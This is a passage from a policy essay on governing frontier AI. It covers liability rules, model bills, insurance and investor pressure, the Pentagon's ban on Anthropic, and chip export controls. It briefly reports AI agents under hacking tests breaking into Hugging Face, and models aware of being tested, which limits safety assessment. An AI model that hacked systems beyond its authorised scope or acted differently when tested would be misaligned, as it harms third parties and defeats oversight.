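The small harm must also share a cause with the catastrophe. Suppose a jury cannot tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk and awards $10 billion either way. If the same tendency to deceive people causes both harms, a safeguard that halves the catastrophic risk may also halve the chance of a small case, and the company still saves $5 billion on average. If the causes differ, the safeguard saves nothing in punitive damages, and the company would do better to stop the small, visible failures and leave the catastrophic risk alone. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is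 a real danger, so he wants the formula to give heavy weight to *E*P.

Estimating *N* may be the hardest part. If experts disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of disaster, the $2 billion award in the drug trial could as easily be $20 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury makes it later, after seeing how the model failed. This advantage is limited, because under his formula the failure can help experts decide which dangers to examine but should not change their estimates of how likely those dangers were.

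The Hugging Face breach is a good example of a warning that the damages Weil proposes might cover. A more capable group of agents could have done far more harm, but none of the remedies California seeks in its lawsuit over the breach depends on how bad it could have been.

### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written two bills for state legislatures to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would create strict liability for catastrophes. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, which would settle, for those models, the dispute over whether software counts as a product.

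| | Catastrophic Harm Act | Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm covered by the state's product liability law |
| What victims must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who may have to pay | Frontier developers that built the model or one it came from | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers |
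| Open weights | Developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release | Developer liable unless someone else altered the model in a way it could not foresee |
| Records | No requirement | Developer keeps safety records for six years; if they are missing, a court may draw conclusions against it |

The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It says that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Both bills would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

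Under the strict liability bill's definition of a frontier model, the developer must have carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, but the model that causes the harm need not have used that many. The bill would therefore cover a small model distilled from a large one if the same company made both.

The bill's main weakness is that it applies only to catastrophes, when a developer is most likely to be judgment-proof. It would work well if a company worth $50 billion caused $5 billion of damage. But it would not give that company enough reason to buy the safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster, because the company could not pay for most of the harm and the bill includes neither Weil's extra damages nor compulsory insurance.

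The bill should also be clearer about misuse. It rules out the defence that a model acted on its own, but it doesn't mention the defence that a human criminal caused the deaths. The institute wants to cover cases such as a model helping with a bioweapon, so a legislature that adopted the bill should state in the text that it covers them.

The product liability bill also covers smaller harms. Its rule on records partly solves the problem of companies that avoid looking for dangers, because a developer with no test results would be in a worse position than one with imperfect results.

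### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed treating AI as a product. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, would let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask a judge to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Liability would then fall on the developer, the company best able to make the model safer. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers. It covers financial loss and psychological harm as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

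The breaches of 2026 led to narrower bills about AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when an agent hacks a computer without a human intending it, according to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would extend the main federal law against hacking to cover this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers:

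- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face breach. It knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did so. The dispute would be about whether it took reasonable steps to isolate and monitor them.

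The bill would also create criminal liability, and Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. This partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, since an executive's fear of prison doesn't depend on how much the company can pay. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the victims of the virus.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Our virus victim's family would be third parties because they had no dealings with the developer.

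### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Some proposals instead offer a company protection from lawsuits if it accepts outside checks. ARI, an advocacy group, calls this the "carrot" in its *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). In principle, a company that doesn't have to fear lawsuits can be more open about its test results.

California's SB 813, the voluntary certification bill described earlier, took this approach. California did not enact it in 2025, and SB 53, which the state passed that year, gives developers no such protection.

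The value of the design depends almost entirely on what the certifier requires. In the example, the company's expected liability is $500 million, so a certificate that removed all of it would be worth $500 million to the company, which would break even if the certifier required the $500 million safeguard. Without that requirement, the certified company would have no liability left to reduce and would lose even the weak incentive it had before.

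Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that shielding companies from liability when they comply with regulations could stop safety practice from advancing beyond what the rules require, at a time when nobody knows what good practice is. Under ordinary tort law, obeying a regulation counts as evidence of care but does not automatically defeat a claim. That already gives companies a reason to comply, while keeping some pressure on them to do more when they discover a danger the regulator missed.

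### Main tool or backup

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should come second to regulation. They value tort law because courts can judge new dangers case by case, and because companies would find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than to influence one agency. But lawsuits can take years or decades, and some harms, such as interference in an election, don't fit a claim for injury or damaged property. They also worry that the companies most willing to release a dangerous model will be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages has little effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe.

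Weil replies that liability should be the core of AI governance because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can measure each ton, but it cannot measure the risk from each decision a developer makes. It is easier to trace a harm to a model once it has happened. He also argues that regulators can only require precautions they know about, whereas a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent new ones. He would deal with overconfident companies by requiring them to carry insurance, because insurers would judge the risk more cautiously.

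The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want legislators to clarify the law before a disaster. Weil would also bar a company from releasing its model unless it could obtain the insurance he proposes, an approach he calls a hybrid of liability and regulation. He also lists harms that liability cannot handle. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead, nobody could realistically hold Meta liable for an accident at OpenAI.

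Van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument on catastrophic risk. Liability is weakest when the first serious harm is also the largest, and a rule requiring precautions in advance does not depend on a small disaster happening first. Weil's argument is stronger for harms that companies can pay for and for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

### Evidence from other industries

Anaesthesia offers some evidence that liability can improve safety. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and studied insurers' files to learn what had gone wrong. Deaths and premiums fell in the following years, although better monitoring equipment arrived at about the same time. Anaesthetists had many small cases to learn from, which AI developers may not have.

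Liability can drive companies to stop making useful products, as it did with vaccines. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted how lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress moved most claims to a no-fault compensation scheme.

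Makers of small aircraft had a similar experience. Cessna stopped building piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production. Weak demand had also hurt the industry in the 1980s, so liability was probably only part of the reason Cessna stopped.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that strict documentation rules helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable, but they offer no measurements to show it.

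The largest AI developers are unlikely to leave the market as the vaccine makers did, because they earn tens of billions of dollars a year and keep much of the gain from a successful model. Open-weight releases are more at risk of ending, because a company that gives its weights away earns little from them directly and could easily decide to stop if it faced five years of strict liability for what strangers do with them.

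## Insurers, investors and customers

The threat of damages has little effect on a company that could not pay them or that thinks a disaster won't happen. An insurer can make the company pay for the risk before any disaster, by charging riskier companies higher premiums. It can also inspect the company, require safeguards and refuse cover. Investors and large customers have some of the same power, because developers need their money.

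Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $2 billion and puts the chance of a full payout this year at 1%. Its expected payout is $20 million, so it charges somewhat more than that. If a $5 million monitoring system would halve the risk, the insurer could take $10 million off the premium, and the developer would save money by installing it.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them, and rejecting claims when they broke the policy's terms.

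### When insurance reduces harm

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets two conditions for regulation by insurance to work. Something must already be stopping companies from taking enough care, and the insurer's efforts must do more good than moral hazard does harm. Trout works at an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, though his employer did not fund the article.

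Insurers often fail the second condition. They may underprice a risk to win customers, and an underwriter may try to increase this year's sales and leave the losses to a successor. Some insurers have encouraged customers to comply superficially, or to hide information that could hurt them in court. A new technology also has few past losses to study, so insurers can't easily tell which safeguards deserve a discount.

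Car insurance is one of the successes. American insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout also cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds, a form of insurance, against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Some small producers with poor environmental records closed, and pollution fell. But the largest producers did not cut their output, which suggests that compulsory insurance has less effect on companies that can already pay for the harm they cause.

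For frontier developers, Trout sees four problems that an insurer could help to correct:

- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. An insurer that covers several developers could fund the research for all of them.
- Competition rewards speed now, while the losses come later. A higher premium brings part of those losses into this year's accounts.
- One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer of several companies has a reason to prevent it.
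- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An insurer may judge the danger more soberly.

He doesn't expect insurance to do much about the largest developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. No company seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and the largest developers could pay that much themselves.

In the earlier example, a $500 million safeguard halves a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A company that could pay $50 billion would save $250 million in expected damages by buying the safeguard. If it also had $20 billion of insurance, priced exactly at the expected payout, it would save another $100 million in premiums. The combined $350 million is still $150 million less than the safeguard costs, because the insurer's loss is limited too.

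An insurer could instead refuse to cover the company unless it adopts the safeguard. This works only if the company must have insurance and cannot get it from a less strict insurer. So Trout proposes a law that would require major developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its customers own). The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be supervising itself.

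A single mutual insurer could not be undercut, but the developers would own the body that was supposed to make them spend more on safety. They would gladly make a reckless rival improve, but they might all prefer to avoid a safeguard that cost each of them more than it saved.

### The nuclear precedent

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has combined compulsory insurance for American nuclear reactors with a limit on liability. It now pays for an accident in three stages:

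1. Each large power plant site carries $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers.
2. If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. The maximum is $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the first two stages provide about $16 billion.
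3. Liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider what else is needed to compensate victims, but it has not set aside the money.

An operator pays its share in annual instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor, so victims of a very large accident might not receive all of the industry's money for more than six years. No accident has yet come close to requiring the second stage. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

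The evidence that this scheme made plants safer is weak. The insurers' engineers inspect plants, and operators with good records get larger premium refunds, so the scheme does reward care. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer after 1979. But federal regulators tightened their rules in the same years, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives that body much of the credit, because operators feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all. That supports Trout's point about shared reputation more than it supports compulsory insurance. The cap on liability may have made operators slightly less careful, since they don't pay for damage above it.

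### How an AI pool could pay for a $100 billion harm

A direct copy of the nuclear scheme would be far too small. With five developers in place of 95 reactors, it would provide about $1.3 billion. Suppose instead that pooled insurers provided $10 billion and that each of the five developers owed up to $8 billion after any member's disaster. The pool would divide a $100 billion harm like this:

| Part of the harm | With a nuclear-style cap | Without a cap |
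|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | Insurers | Insurers |
| Next $40 billion | Five developers, $8 billion each | Five developers, $8 billion each |
| Last $50 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | The responsible developer |
| Responsible developer's total | $8 billion | $58 billion |

The $8 billion charge would give every developer a strong reason to worry about its rivals' safety, much stronger than a reactor operator has. But applying the cap to the richest companies would be a mistake. Without a pool, a developer that could pay would owe the full $100 billion, so a capped pool would cut its bill by 92%. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (the S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public).

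Congress capped nuclear liability because utilities would not build reactors without a limit. AI companies don't need that encouragement because they are already building frontier models. Trout has argued elsewhere for strict but limited liability for some catastrophic accidents, and a limit makes a risk easier to insure. A law could keep the risk easier to insure by limiting what insurers and other developers owe, while leaving the responsible developer liable for the rest.

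### What insurers will cover now

According to the broker Aon, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under older policies that don't mention AI. Customers and insurers can therefore argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states.

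Less has changed so far than those filings suggest. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which gives the count, describes the rollout as limited. AIG, one of the large insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, told them it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to policies that protect directors and professionals. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will recommend that clients go elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion.

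Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time, but an error in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies that rely on it.

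Specialist AI policies exist, but their coverage limits are low. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that several American bills treat as catastrophic. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

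The largest developers hold the usual corporate policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. A later Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times, quoted the chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, who said that the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include several of the catastrophes that legislators worry about most.

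Anthropic likewise warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance with early insurance against hacking, where silent cover and exclusions also came before specialist policies.

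Insurers already influence safety a little, because some test how often a model makes mistakes before they cover it. Brokers and insurers predict that insurers will also demand safeguards from developers. But insurers have little power to do so while developers can operate without their cover, and the largest developers now operate without cover for catastrophes.

### Investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $107 billion, including private sales. The shares ended the first day 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Demand was strong even though the company had given investors 93 pages of risks, including models that act on their own to cause harm and criminals who use them to build weapons (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback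 from runaway AI*).

The law on share offerings requires a company to describe its risks but not to reduce them. Shareholders can sue over a materially misleading prospectus, so a long list of dangers partly protects the company. The list still has some value to outsiders, because a company has less room to be vague about a problem when investors can sue over what it left out. In a draft, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

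The same document shows how the need for revenue can discourage caution. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier and called the returns on its safety spending unclear. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of these agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. That is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so a long pause in sales of new models could become very expensive.

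Thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Yet 11 days after the listing, the company delayed training its next model. The money it had just raised may have made the delay easier, or the approaching sale may have discouraged it from delaying sooner, but there is no good evidence for either explanation.

At OpenAI, safety problems seem to have affected the share offering, rather than the offering affecting safety. Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By November, OpenAI was not planning to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

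Lenders could require audits or safeguards as a condition of a loan, but a company with $131 billion can usually refuse such terms. Bond prices are also a poor guide to the worst risks. As thezvi points out, shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so neither price needs to reflect that danger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited lenders' terms or shareholder lawsuits as a reason for its pauses in 2026.

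Shareholder suits have changed safety oversight in other industries. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and create a channel for employees' concerns. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, and the reforms came only after the crashes.

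David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force, suggests that insurance could also help enforce the White House Accord. He predicts that if executives ignored a danger reported by their company's internal team, their insurer might refuse to pay when someone sued them. That risk could backfire by giving executives a reason to keep such reports out of writing.

### What customers can demand

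A large customer can require safeguards without a new law by refusing to buy unless the developer provides them. It could ask for an outside audit, prompt notice of incidents and proof of insurance, and write each into the contract so that it can leave or sue if the developer doesn't comply. Large companies already practically require their suppliers to carry general liability and cyber insurance, according to Trout. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 without long-term contracts, the Los Angeles Times reports, so either could have pressed hard for better safeguards. But customers mostly want to protect themselves, and may not pay extra to protect strangers from a virus.

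Governments have more reason than private customers to care about harm to third parties. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits, especially in health and defence, and to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Since November 2025, the US Defense Department has been phasing in a similar rule for cybersecurity, which requires many contractors to prove they meet security standards before they can win work. Some need a certificate from an outside assessor. A rule like this for AI could cover a developer's internal research as well as the product it sells, but it would bind only companies that wanted the contract.

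### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A large buyer can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

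On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the dispute and the two lawsuits that followed.

The department argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a product whose supplier decides which lawful orders it will carry out. Hegseth found that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Anthropic argues that it had openly enforced limits on customers' use of its product and that the government was punishing it for its views. It says the ban violated its right to free speech and misused a law meant for threats to national security.

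The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside a parallel order issued under a law that applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that the government was motivated by "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the main ban, which was issued under a different law that covers "any person" who manipulates how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge did not think Congress meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

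The ban did not make Anthropic give up its restrictions. The contract was worth only about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of July, though the ban on contractors may have cost it more. A smaller developer that relied on military work would have found it much harder to refuse.

The appeals court's reasoning could also affect safeguards against catastrophes. A developer may train its model to refuse to write code for cyberattacks, and military hackers may want that code. The department would still have to find a national security risk before excluding the developer. But on the majority's reading, the developer could not defeat the ban just by showing that it had added the refusal for safety.

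## Control of chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because officials can count chips and block their sale, few companies can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide.

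Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second when it runs at 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the usual threshold in American laws, would take about 32,000 of these chips three months. They would draw around 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A developer would need fewer of the newer, faster chips, but the run would still use enough electricity for the power company to notice.

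### From the chip factory to the training run

A government can act at several points in the supply chain:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Governments can stop it from selling them to a rival's factories or repairing the ones already there.
- TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips, which also need high-bandwidth memory from one of a few suppliers. The United States tightened its controls on this memory and on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.
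- Nvidia designs most AI chips, so export licences for a few products cover much of the market.
- Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. They know how many each customer uses, and they can cut a customer off. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's work, as well as check who the customer was.
- A law can require developers to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this for runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
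- After a sale, a government can require proof of where the chip is.

American officials have mostly used these powers to keep the best chips from China. That can change who builds a powerful model, but it doesn't directly affect how carefully they build it. A government could instead attach safety conditions to every large purchase or rental, whatever the buyer's nationality. For example, it could forbid anyone to supply more than 10,000 chips to a developer that had not isolated its test systems from the internet. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach that export controls on China could not have prevented.

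### Approved sales, deliveries and smuggling

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed a new chip, the H800, to stay within the limits, and the Commerce Department restricted it in October 2023. In the meantime, DeepSeek acquired H800s and reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of them.

In December 2025, Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the H800 but older than Nvidia's best chips. A rule issued in January 2026 required the exporter to show that the sale would not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). China could import no more than half the number sold in the United States, and the US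 government would take up to 25% of the revenue (Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*). None of these terms covers how the buyer tests or contains the models it trains.

Licensing records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December and May, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

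Far fewer chips reached China than the US approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that suppliers had delivered no H200s by May, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. If each chip cost about $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approved total. A single company that had all of them could still finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

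Smuggling may have supplied more chips than the licences did. In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

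The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but it is hard to tell by how much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Differences in talent, data and spending could explain some of that gap, and the gap would be larger without smuggled and rented chips. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 suggests that there may be no useful gap in some dangerous abilities.

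### Slow enforcement against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. They therefore need a licence to obtain American exports and will probably not get one.

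Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing came only after Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of spying for China, a suspicion Beijing calls groundless. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

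The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A smuggler can register a new company much faster, so a list that officials update once a year will mostly contain companies that have already smuggled chips.

### The November rule on rented computing

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its main threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access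 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders new Nvidia chips and plans to rent 2,000 H100s' worth of computing to a Chinese developer. The rule works like this:

1. The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
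2. Because the rental exceeds the threshold, the supplier needs a licence. It would need one even if the customer were the developer's subsidiary in another country, or a foreign company training a model on the developer's behalf.
3. If the data centre had bought its chips for other customers and took on the Chinese developer later, it would need permission for the change.
4. If the rental had already begun before the rule, the data centre would have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop.

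Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out most of these duties. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

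The threshold is well placed to block frontier training but not smaller runs. With 750 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take almost 11 years. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months.

The rule may also exceed the department's powers, and a data centre that challenged it in court would have a reasonable argument. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised companies that renting out computing was a service and not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. It now says its 2023 rules already banned these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

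Companies have nevertheless started to comply. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also covers advanced chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad. Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments of these chips while they wait for licences.

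### The defence bill and location checks

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

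- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and anything comparable to China for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions against remote access. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).
- The Match Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan time to match American limits on chipmaking machines, and then direct the administration to impose the limits on their companies anyway. ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China.
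- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The length of the Blackwell ban has changed repeatedly. In January, a House committee approved a ban of at least two years, and Lau and colleagues describe a later draft that would have made it permanent. In July, Beijing denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

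One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not reply that quickly to a computer in Singapore. But a slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, and a smuggler who extracted the key could use it on a device near the trusted computer while the chip was somewhere else.

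Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to run software that can report where its chips are. The software should make smuggling harder, but it would not show who is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

### Which aim the measures serve

| Measure | Main aim | Position on 4 December 2026 |
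|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips and chipmaking machines sold to China | Deny computing to a rival | In force |
| Interim rule on overseas rental | Deny computing to a rival | In force |
| AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts | Deny computing to a rival | Not passed |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Mostly denial, with some conditions on large data-centre operators | Never enforced, now rescinded |
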